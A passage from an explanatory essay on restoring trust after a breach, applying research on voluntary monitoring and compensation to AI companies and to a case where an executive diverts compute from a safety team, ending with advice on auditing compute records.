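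An outside check also seems to build more trust if the company volunteers for it. Kazuya Nakayachi and Motoki Watabe (2005) found that people trusted an organisation more after it chose to accept monitoring and penalties, but that imposing the same measures did little to raise trust. If the same holds for AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI would gain more trust by widening their evaluators' access now than by waiting for a law to require it.

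These experiments all used games or invented scenarios, mostly with small stakes, and none took place in an AI company. The evidence is strongest for compensation and consistent good behaviour, mixed for apologies, and thinner for new rules and outside checks. The experiments also measured whether people trusted again, not whether that trust was deserved, and a charming executive might regain his colleagues' trust and then take the chips again.

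The safety team can protect itself by asking for the weekly compute record for the next two quarters and having an outside auditor compare it with the logs. If chips go missing again in that time, the safety lead should take the record to the board instead of accepting another apology.
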